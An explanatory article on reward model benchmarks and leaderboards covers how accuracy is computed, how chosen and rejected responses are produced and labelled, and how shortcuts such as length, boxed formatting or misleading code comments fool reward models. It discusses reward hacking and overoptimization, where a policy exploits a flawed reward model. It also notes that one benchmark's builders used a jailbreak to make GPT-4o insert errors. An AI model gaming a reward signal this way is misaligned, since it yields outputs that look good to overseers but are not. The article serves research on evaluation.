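# Reward model benchmarks and leaderboards, and why their rankings mislead

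## What is a reward model benchmark, and how is its score computed?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and rates how good the response is, usually with a single number. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a reward model on many such comparisons so that it can score any new response. They then use the scores to guide a language model's training or to pick the best of several drafts.

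A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses, with labels that mark some responses as better than others. It tests whether a reward model gives the better responses higher scores. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such toolkit, RewardBench, with a public leaderboard of more than 80 models. Other groups have since built their own. People who train language models consult the rankings when choosing a reward model, assuming that a higher-ranked one will lead to better results later.

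### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Training starts from preference data. A labeller, usually a person and sometimes another language model, reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The pick becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected response. To get from picks to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It ties the probability of a pick to the scores of the two responses:

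$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $e$ is approximately 2.718. The left side is the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ scores one point higher, and 95% when it scores three points higher.

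Training adjusts the reward model's internal parameters, written $\theta$, so that the picks in the data become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_\theta(x,y_r) - r_\theta(x,y_c)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, $r_\theta$ is the score under the current parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the pair's scores more strongly.

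The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, and neither does adding a different constant for each prompt. A score of 4.2 from one reward model therefore can't be compared directly with a 3.1 from another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to recentre each reward model's scores before comparing them, so that responses from the language model before optimisation averaged zero.

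A scalar reward model outputs only a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into that score. A generative judge (or generative reward model) is a language model that writes its verdict or rating as text, often after reasoning.

### What the scores are for

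Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect preference data and train a reward model on it, then optimize the language model against the reward model. In this last step, the language model is called the policy. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with new responses. One common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which restrains how much the policy can change in one update. Many developers also subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They measure this drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two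 probability distributions differ.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the winner:

$$y^{*} = \underset{y_j \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x, y_j)$$

With $n = 16$, the reward model selects one of sixteen drafts, all of which the policy could already produce. In RLHF, thousands of updates can shift the policy towards responses it would hardly ever have produced at the start.

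### Why the field wanted a cheap test

The obvious way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and see how good the policy becomes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, treat this as the ultimate test but call it "prohibitively expensive", and cost limited them to testing nine reward models this way. Each reward model ranked responses sampled from the same eight-billion-parameter language model, and the team then trained a copy of that model on the resulting pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models' answers, cast 12,190 votes on the results. The team trained the models with direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of pairs and is simpler than PPO. They caution that another training method or starting model might give a different outcome.

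When a reward model is tested by training a policy on it, the result also depends on how the training is done. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists choices that can affect the result, including the algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of computing. A poor policy may therefore reflect a poor reward model or a badly tuned run. The survey also notes that human approval supplies both the training signal and the final grade, so the graders may miss the same flaws the labellers missed.

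*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring an average eight-billion-parameter reward model on the benchmark took about 8 minutes, while one PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs. That run used 768 GPU-hours, about 25 times as many as the team used to score 160 reward models.

### One item, worked by hand

Benchmarks save this money by removing the policy from the test. An item consists of a prompt, one chosen response and one or more rejected responses, all written in advance. The reward model scores each response separately, and it wins the item if the chosen response gets the highest score. Accuracy is the share of items won:

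$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\, r(x_i, y_i^{c}) > \max_{j}\, r(x_i, y_{ij}^{r}) \right]$$

$N$ is the number of items, $y_i^{c}$ is the chosen response of item $i$, and $y_{ij}^{r}$ is its $j$-th rejected response. The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" The chosen response names Canberra and a rejected response names Melbourne. A reward model scores them 1.4 and 0.9, respectively. It earns a point because it scored the chosen response higher, and it would earn the same point if the margin were 0.01 or 10. A model that assigned scores at random would get half of such pairs right on average, so the random baseline is 50%.

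Now add two more rejected responses to the same item: a curt "Perth", which scores −0.6, and a long, well-organized answer that names Sydney, which scores 1.7. The chosen response still beats two of its three rivals, but 1.4 is less than 1.7 and the item counts as a loss. There is no partial credit. Under random scoring each of the four responses is equally likely to come out on top, which puts the baseline at 25%. (Multiplying three coin flips would give 12.5%, but the three comparisons are not independent, because the same chosen score enters all of them.)

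RewardBench compares one chosen response with one rejected response, while RewardBench 2 mostly compares one chosen response with three rejected ones. Malik and colleagues adopted the larger format to leave more room between chance and a perfect score. Random guessing scores 50% on pairs and 25% on items with four responses, so an accuracy of 60% is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score on pairs, but nearly half of the way on items with four responses. Raw percentages from the two formats are therefore not comparable.

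### From items to a rank

A leaderboard has to compress thousands of wins and losses into one number, and its makers decide how. RewardBench groups its items into subsets and the subsets into five sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety, Reasoning and Prior Sets, the last of which gathers test data from older preference datasets. Within most sections every prompt counts equally, so a large subset weighs more than a small one. In Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues raised the weight of the mathematics items until mathematics and code counted the same. They then averaged the five sections, giving Prior Sets half weight because they considered that data noisy. For the top model in their 2024 table, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, the sum runs:

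$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

The benchmark ranks models by this figure. Changing the weights can move a model several places. In the same table, stablelm-2-12b-chat ranks eighth with 77.4, an average lowered by its 48.4 on Prior Sets. Across the other four sections, it would average 81.0 and rank sixth.

RewardBench 2 computes its final score as the plain average of six domain scores, so an item in a small domain affects the result more than an item in a large one. The domain for precise instructions has 160 items and the domain for staying on topic has 495, so each item in the first counts about three times as much as each item in the second.

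### Comparing scores with results

Accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a proxy for the quality of a policy's responses after training or selection with the reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes this measure as common practice but treats how well it predicts performance as an unsettled question. In validation studies, researchers record the benchmark score and downstream result of several reward models and compute how closely the two agree.

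Two coefficients serve for this, both running from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For each reward model, one takes the distance of its benchmark score from the average score and the distance of its downstream result from the average result, and multiplies the two. The sum of these products, divided by a term for the spread of both sets of values, is the coefficient:

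$$\rho_{\text{Pearson}} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of values, so it measures only how closely the two orders agree. An example with five invented reward models shows how much the coefficients can differ.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Downstream result | Rank by accuracy | Rank by result |
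|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 74 | 58 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 76 | 56 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 78 | 54 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 82 | 52 | 1 | 4 |

The average accuracy is 70 and the average result is 50. Multiplying model A's distances from these averages gives (−30) × (−20) = 600, while the other four models contribute 124 in total. The Pearson correlation is 724 / √(1160 × 520) = 0.93, but the Spearman correlation is 0. The high Pearson correlation comes almost entirely from model A, which is far below average on both measures. The benchmark ranks the other four models, the only ones anyone would consider using, in reverse order, and without A the Pearson correlation falls to −0.98. A high Pearson correlation can therefore mean that a benchmark detects terrible reward models and little more, so the range of models in a validation study matters as much as the coefficient.

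### Overoptimization

Even a reward model that orders most responses correctly remains an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and optimization seeks out the responses that it scores too highly. Overoptimization is the state in which further training, or selection from more samples, keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, smaller reward models learned from most of those labels, and the team then optimized against the smaller models. Under both PPO and best-of-n sampling the gold score rose at first and later declined. For best-of-n sampling the curve followed

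$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and at twice that distance it is gone.

More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The exact curve is less certain than the slow growth, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The paper also tested only best-of-n sampling and an idealized form of reinforcement learning, without training a policy.

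## How are the chosen and rejected responses produced and labelled?

Whoever builds a benchmark decides where to get its prompts, responses and labels, and those decisions determine what a high accuracy means.

Five benchmarks cover most of the methods that builders have tried. RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) came first. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE; Frick et al., 2024) draws on real users' votes and on questions with checkable answers. RMB (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) sorts users' requests into 49 scenarios and uses a language model to rate the responses. JudgeBench (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) pairs right and wrong answers to difficult questions. RewardBench 2 (2025) uses a different method for each of its six domains.

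| Benchmark | Size | Source of prompts | Writers of responses | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs in the four main sections | Mostly existing evaluation sets | Many models, some people | Model strength, model ratings and known answers, with manual checks |
| PPE, human votes | 16,038 pairs | Chatbot Arena users | 20 leading models | One user's vote per pair |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | Five existing benchmarks | 4 models | Automatic answer checks |
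| RMB | More than 17,000 pairs | Mostly real users' requests | 14 models | GPT-4 ratings |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Hard exam, puzzle and contest questions | GPT-4o | Automatic answer checks |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | About 70% unreleased user queries | 20 models, some people | Differs by domain |

### Where the prompts come from

RewardBench had no predecessor to copy, so Lambert and colleagues took evaluation sets that already existed and turned them into pairs. Leaving aside Prior Sets, the result has 358 items in Chat, 456 in Chat Hard, 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning. (Some later papers, *RM-R1* (2025) among them, swap the figures for Safety and Reasoning.)

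The Chat prompts come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two collections of open-ended requests for testing chatbots. Both already had stored responses from many models. For AlpacaEval, the team treated the stronger model's response as the chosen one. The easiest subset pairs GPT-4 Turbo, which had won 97.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, with Alpaca 7B, which had won 26.5%. Another subset pairs two models of unequal strength whose answers average almost the same length, 1,790 and 1,774 characters, so length is little help in telling them apart. For MT-Bench, the team used GPT-4's existing ratings. Easy pairs match a response rated 10 with one rated 1, while hard pairs, which go into Chat Hard, match a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6.

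Of the 456 items in Chat Hard, 419 come from LLMBar, much of which was written to fool language models acting as judges. In LLMBar's largest subset, the rejected response is a competent answer to a closely related but different instruction.

Safety contains two kinds of item. In the first, the prompt is dangerous or offensive and the chosen response is a refusal. For 200 of these items, GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and Dolphin, an uncensored model, wrote the harmful responses. The second kind, with 250 items, uses harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and the refusal is the rejected response. In one, the user asks how to describe an assassination in a book, and the chosen response gives writing tips. A reward model that always favoured refusals could get up to 490 of the 740 items right, but it would get the 250 items with harmless prompts wrong.

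The Reasoning category is mainly code. It has 164 programming tasks in each of six languages, and each item pairs a correct solution with a version that contains a bug. The two often differ by only one or two tokens (words or fragments of words). The other 447 items are mathematics problems, each pairing a reference solution with a wrong one from a variant of GPT-4.

Several people then checked the pairs by hand. They were told to drop items in which both responses were wrong, but not to skip an item because the choice was hard, since that would make the benchmark artificially easy. They removed about 10% of the MT-Bench material. They also removed an AlpacaEval pair in which both responses invented an answer to a question about what an old chat program called MCMA did. The checks were looser on matters of taste. Many of the hard MT-Bench pairs differed mostly in style, such as length, and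 the checkers kept the existing order if they could see some reason for it. Lambert and colleagues list the lack of human preference data as a limitation of the four main sections.

Reusing test sets creates another problem, because developers also test finished policies on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. If a reward model benchmark shares prompts with the tests later used to grade the policy, the two scores may agree partly because of the overlap. Malik and colleagues make this argument, and for RewardBench 2 they compared their prompts with twenty widely used evaluations to make sure none matched.

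The alternative is to collect prompts that people actually typed. RMB takes most of its roughly 3,200 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. It sorts them into 37 scenarios for helpfulness, such as summarizing a text or fixing code, and 12 for harmlessness, such as privacy or self-harm. The scenarios are separate because people want different things in different settings. For example, a short answer suits a summary but not necessarily a story. RMB also leaves out requests that a weak model already handled well. RewardBench 2 uses WildChat prompts too, but ones that the WildChat team had not released, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them.

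### Which models write the responses

Zhou and colleagues took responses from 14 models chosen to span the public leaderboards, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet near the top to a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters near the bottom. This range makes it easy to find two responses of different quality for almost any prompt, and the team prioritized pairs from different models.

Tan and colleagues considered pairing responses from different models for JudgeBench but rejected the idea. If a strong model writes the right answer and a weak one the wrong answer, the wrong one may be too easy to spot. Models also have recognizable styles, so a judge could choose by style rather than content. And language model judges tend to favour their own writing. JudgeBench therefore takes both responses in every pair from GPT-4o.

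Building the pairs from GPT-4o's responses puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge, because the pairs consist of questions it could not answer reliably. To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs correctly and GPT-4o judged 56.6% correctly. On the Claude pairs, GPT-4o scored 53.9% and Claude 44.8%. (The team showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a score can fall below 50%.) Each of the two models therefore ranked below the other on pairs built from its own responses. The gaps between other models were similar on both sets, so the bias seems to affect mainly the model that wrote the responses.

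Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and compared how different reward models ranked them. Reward models built on a Llama, Qwen or Tulu model tended to rank that family's responses slightly higher than other reward models did. A benchmark whose responses all come from one model could therefore favour reward models from the same family, which is why RewardBench 2 uses responses from a broad pool of models.

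PPE's correctness set combines the two approaches. All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, so differences in style between models can't reveal which responses are correct. PPE repeats this process with four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o mini, so no single model's responses dominate the set.

### What makes one response worse

A builder can get a bad response by waiting for a model to make a mistake or by causing one. JudgeBench uses only mistakes that occurred by themselves. Its procedure works on any dataset that comes with known answers and a program to check them:

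1. Sample several responses to a question from a strong model.
2. Run the checking program on each response.
3. Discard the question if the responses are all right or all wrong.
4. Pair a right response with a wrong one.

The third step selects for difficulty. Tan and colleagues reason that if a model answers a question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, it will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The final set has 154 pairs on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

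Some of the checking programs marked correct solutions as wrong because of their formatting, so a judge could have picked the response labelled correct by noticing the other's odd format. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mini extract the answer from each response regardless of format, and they dropped every response on which the program and GPT-4o mini disagreed.

Adding errors deliberately takes less work than finding natural ones, and it can be done on any topic. RewardBench's buggy code and many LLMBar items contain deliberate errors. Frick and colleagues object that such errors don't resemble those found when a reward model is in use, because the benchmark builder's method determines what the errors look like and where they occur.

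While building the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested how much the method of producing wrong responses matters. They sampled some responses normally and instructed a model to insert subtle factual errors into others. Items with only errors that arose naturally were the hardest for reward models, which suggests that reward models are good at noticing planted mistakes. The team had too few natural errors to fill the domain, so it kept a mixture of both kinds.

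### Who or what decides the label

PPE uses both of the main alternatives to having a benchmark's builders judge the responses themselves. For the first half, Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, balanced so that each of 20 leading models appeared equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and kept 16,038 of the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages, though a little over half are in English. The voters were not told what counts as a good answer, so the labels reflect what users prefer when they ask their own questions.

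Human preference votes are also noisy. The most accurate judge in PPE's results, a combination of several language models, matched only 68.6% of the votes, where guessing would match half. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for older preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagree among themselves. A reward model that scores 65% on such data may be close to the best possible result, although the same score on arithmetic would be poor.

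Much of the noise cancels out over many votes. When the combined judge ranked the 20 models by how often it preferred their responses, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from the votes. But averaging doesn't remove errors that voters share. Tan and colleagues argue that crowds become unreliable as questions get harder, because few people can verify a long proof or program in the time they are willing to spend. Voters may then favour the response that looks more plausible or is longer.

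Tan and colleagues instead propose prioritizing instruction-following over correctness, and correctness over style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. "Madrid" is better than both, even if the response is awkwardly worded.

PPE's second half applies the same idea with automatic checks. Its questions come from five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, MATH for mathematics, GPQA for graduate-level science, MBPP-Plus for programming and IFEval for precise instructions. Each benchmark has its own way of checking a response, such as running the code or comparing the final answer with a key. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. When very few responses to a multiple-choice question are correct, one that the check marks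 as correct may be a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning behind it.

Labels based on automatic correctness checks don't depend on anyone's taste, but they exist only for tasks where a program can recognize a right answer. *J4R* (2025) criticizes JudgeBench for this limitation, since its 350 pairs cover mathematics, code, knowledge questions and logic puzzles but leave out many other kinds of reasoning. A program can't check a condolence letter or advice about a difficult colleague in this way. Even where a program can check correctness, the label may not match a user's preference, since the user may like a fluent wrong answer better than a clumsy right one.

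A language model can label any response cheaply. In RMB, GPT-4 listed up to five features that a good response to each request should have, then rated each response from 1 to 5 based on how many of them it found. Zhou and colleagues paired responses with different ratings and kept only pairs whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points, to exclude the easiest comparisons. The ratings also let them compare two harmless responses and prefer the more considerate one, whereas RewardBench mostly compares a refusal with harmful text.

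Three people checked the labels on a random sample of RMB's pairs. They agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. The corresponding figures for RewardBench's pairs were 74.8% and 89.1%. The disagreement is partly human noise, but it limits what a high score can mean. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.8% on RMB's helpfulness pairs, so it agreed with GPT-4's labels more often than the human annotators did. Gains above the human agreement rate may reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences rather than an improvement people would notice.

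GPT-4's labels might also be biased towards related models. GPT-4o ranks first overall on RMB, which is consistent with such a bias, but it was also one of the strongest models available at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it on helpfulness, so the bias can't fully explain the rankings.

### RewardBench 2, domain by domain

Malik and colleagues started from about 3,000 prompts and discarded more than a third of them. They labelled and filtered the data differently in each of the six domains, depending on what could be verified there.

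Factuality has 475 items and no answer key, because the prompts are ordinary user questions. GPT-4o first labelled the responses as accurate or inaccurate, and the team combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four without relying on GPT-4o's labels. The team discarded items where the two models disagreed, which removed about 30%. Agreement between models from two developers is better evidence than one model's label, but it can't catch errors that both models make. The team spot-checked examples but did not verify every one.

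For the 160 items on precise instructions, Malik and colleagues added a constraint to a user's prompt, such as avoiding the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. A small program, called a verifier function, checks whether a response follows the constraint. It is unclear whether a response that follows the constraint but is otherwise poor should beat a good response that ignores it. Malik and colleagues reduced this problem by taking all four responses from the same model, so that their general quality is similar. They also removed constraints that ruin almost any text, including one that required successive words to start with successive letters of the alphabet.

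Mathematics has 183 items. The team sampled five solutions from each of eight models and took the most common final answer as correct. Because models can share a mistake, and because differences in rounding or units confuse automatic comparison, people then checked every item. One of them gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is:

| Label | What the response does | Final answer |
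|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Examines the angles, then the sides | Acute scalene |
| Rejected | Claims that 80° is greater than 90° | Obtuse |
| Rejected | Defines "obtuse" correctly, then applies it because 80° is the largest angle | Obtuse |
| Rejected | Defines "obtuse" correctly, then claims that 80° is more than 90° | Obtuse |

All three rejected responses reach the same wrong answer, and two of them state the right definition first. A reward model that rewards steps that look sound could easily score one of them above the chosen response.

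The 450 safety items are adapted from CoCoNot, an earlier dataset of requests that a model should decline or only partly fulfil. Each item has one chosen response that declines and three rejected responses that comply. GPT-4o judged the responses against written rules for each type of request, and people verified every item. Recent models refused so consistently that the team had to use weak or uncensored models, or trick ordinary ones, to get enough bad responses. In one item, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the chosen response declines because of the risk of infection. That label reflects a policy, since no fact settles whether a model should help. The team left out several categories on which developers disagree, but the safety items still reward only caution, whereas RewardBench includes 250 harmless prompts where refusing is the wrong choice.

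Focus, the largest domain with 495 items, covers whether a response answers the question asked. A language model slightly rewrote each user's prompt, and the responses to the rewritten prompts became the rejected ones. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the rejected responses discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. These responses may be accurate and well written, but they answer a different question. Because the labels follow from how the builders produced the responses, they verified the method and did not check each item.

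### Scoring questions with several right answers

The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 prompts that the builders wrote with some help from AI models. A typical prompt is a request for a color of the rainbow. Seven answers are correct and any number are wrong, so the usual rule of one chosen response per item doesn't work. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without scoring any correct answer much higher than the other correct ones.

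The score combines two tests. If $C$ is the set of correct answers to prompt $x$ and $W$ the set of wrong ones, the first test requires

$$\min_{c \in C} r(x,c) > \max_{w \in W} r(x,w),$$

which means that the lowest-scoring correct answer still beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The second compares the size of that margin with the spread among the correct answers:

$$\min_{c \in C} r(x,c) - \max_{w \in W} r(x,w) > \max_{c \in C} r(x,c) - \min_{c \in C} r(x,c).$$

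Malik and colleagues take a weighted combination of the results. Two invented reward models show why they added the second test:

| Answer | Correct? | Score from model F | Score from model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Green | Yes | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Violet | Yes | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Brown | No | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Black | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both models pass the first test, with a margin of 1.2 between violet and brown. Model F's correct answers lie within 0.6 points of each other, so it passes the second test too. Model G's span 3.6 points, so it fails. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, model G's two-point gap between red and green predicts that people would pick red 88% of the time, although the answers are equally good. In training, a policy would gain three times as much reward from model G by changing "violet" to "red" as by changing "brown" to "violet", so it would learn to always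 answer "red" more strongly than to answer correctly.

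## Can a reward model pick the right response for a superficial reason?

A reward model wins a benchmark item whenever the chosen response gets the highest score, whatever feature of the text raised that score. Suppose the chosen responses in a benchmark are usually longer than the rejected ones. A reward model that simply prefers long answers will win most items, and its accuracy will look like good judgement. Formatting can serve as the same kind of shortcut, and so can the recognizable style of a particular model or a trace of how the builders made the pair. (A generative judge has one more route, since it can reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning.)

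Reward models can learn shortcuts, such as favoring longer responses, from their training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites measurements showing that the longer response is chosen 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. This shortcut becomes harmful in RLHF because a policy can lengthen an answer much more easily than it can make it correct.

### The boxed answers in RewardBench

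Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that in RewardBench's 447 mathematics items, the chosen response, a reference solution, always puts its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame. The rejected response, which is wrong, always puts its answer under the heading "# Answer". For example, one item asks for angle B of a triangle inscribed in a circle, where AB is a diameter and angle A is 14°. The chosen response ends with a boxed 76°, and the rejected one ends with "# Answer" and 90.

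A rule that looks only for the box would get all 447 items right without doing any mathematics. Mathematics counts for half of the Reasoning section, so the same rule with random guesses on the code items would score about 75% on the section.

Wu and colleagues tested whether reward models use the giveaway by swapping the two formats without changing the solutions. The swap would lower the box-finding rule's accuracy from 100% to zero. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar reward model near the top of the leaderboard, fell from 95% to 73%. Its choices on most items must therefore have depended on something other than the format, but the format determined its choice on at least a fifth of them. InternLM2-20B-Reward rose from 94% to 95%. The two models' mathematics scores are within a point of each other on the original items but 22 points apart after the swap.

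### Changing the wording but not the ranking

The format swap is one of 28 transformations in reWordBench. Each changes RewardBench's items in a way that shouldn't affect which response is better. Wu and colleagues used them to test ten leading models from December 2024, seven of them scalar reward models and three generative judges. The table gives some results for the same Skywork model.

| Transformation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
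|---|---|---|
| Add spaces around punctuation marks | 92% | 91% |
| Replace a letter with its keyboard neighbour in 30% of words | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Add the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| Add "# bad" to the correct program and "# good" to the buggy one | 93% | 22% |
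| Paste each program after the end of the other | 93% | 15% |

The last two changes are meant to mislead the models. Python ignores comments and never runs code after a function's final return statement, so the correct program still works. All ten models' scores fell to between 10% and 63% when the comments mislabelled the programs. Marking both programs "# bad" lowered most models' scores only slightly, which suggests that the models treated the comments as evidence of quality.

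Paraphrasing is more worrying because it isn't meant to trick the model. Llama 3 70B rewrote the texts with instructions to preserve their meaning, and the Skywork model still lost 16 points. Some of that loss may come from errors in the paraphrases, which could have changed a meaning or blurred the difference between two responses. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of them by hand.

Models also lost different amounts of accuracy, so their ranking changed. For 18 of the 28 transformations, the scalar reward model with the highest accuracy beforehand was no longer first afterward.

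The team then trained a reward model to depend less on wording. Its training data gave each response a human rating $s$, and the team added a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of every response $y$. Training minimized the average of

$$\left(r(x,y)-s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\right)^2,$$

where the first term pulls the score towards the rating and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The constant $\alpha$, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty. Compared with a model trained without the second term, the new model scored 1.7 to 5.7 points lower on the four main sections of RewardBench. On the transformed items it scored higher in every section except Safety.

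Both models were then used for best-of-n sampling, each picking one of 64 responses per prompt. A language model judge preferred the more robust model's picks in up to 59% of comparisons, so RewardBench would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. The judge was a Llama 3 70B model, like the one that wrote the paraphrases, so its preferences may account for part of the advantage. Length doesn't explain the advantage, because the more robust model still won 57 to 58% of best-of-n comparisons when the two responses differed by at most three tokens.

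### RM-Bench and its grid of styles

reWordBench changes the items of an existing benchmark. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, instead built a new one that varies style and correctness separately. They illustrate the problem with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat, scored by a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
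| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong: the "entanglement" sentence with an extra clause about paradox | 4.66 |

Getting the physics right added 0.01 to the score, and the extra clause added 0.19. If a score is roughly the sum of a part for content, $q$, and a part for style, $b$, then the reward model wins an item when

$$q_c - q_r > b_r - b_c,$$

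with $c$ for the chosen response and $r$ for the rejected one. Here the left side is 0.01. The reward model wins when the styles match, because the right side is then zero, and loses when the wrong answer is the longer one.

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, and GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, so a reward model can't usually win by recognizing a stronger author. How the wrong responses arose depends on the domain:

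- **Chat (129 prompts).** Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. People checked both versions.
- **Mathematics (529) and code (228).** GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept one right and one wrong attempt. Answer keys and test programs supplied the labels.
- **Safety (441).** For 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, the rejected response is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be overcautious. For 284 harmful prompts, the chosen response is GPT-4o's refusal, and the rejected one comes from an uncensored Llama model.

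GPT-4o normally writes detailed answers with Markdown, the markup behind headings, bullet points and bold text. The team had it remove the Markdown from each response to get a plain version, then summarize the plain version to get a concise one. In Chat, the chosen responses average 423, 351 and 40 tokens in these three styles. Each prompt now has three chosen and three rejected responses, which makes nine comparisons and a 3×3 grid of accuracies. An invented reward model might produce this grid:

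| Chosen response | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Detailed | 90 | 72 | 50 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 96 | 84 | 74 |

Easy accuracy averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the chosen response has the more elaborate style, and comes to (90 + 96 + 84) / 3 = 90. Normal accuracy averages the diagonal, where the styles match, and comes to 72. Hard accuracy averages the cells above the diagonal, where the rejected response is more elaborate, and comes to 40. The overall average is 67.3.

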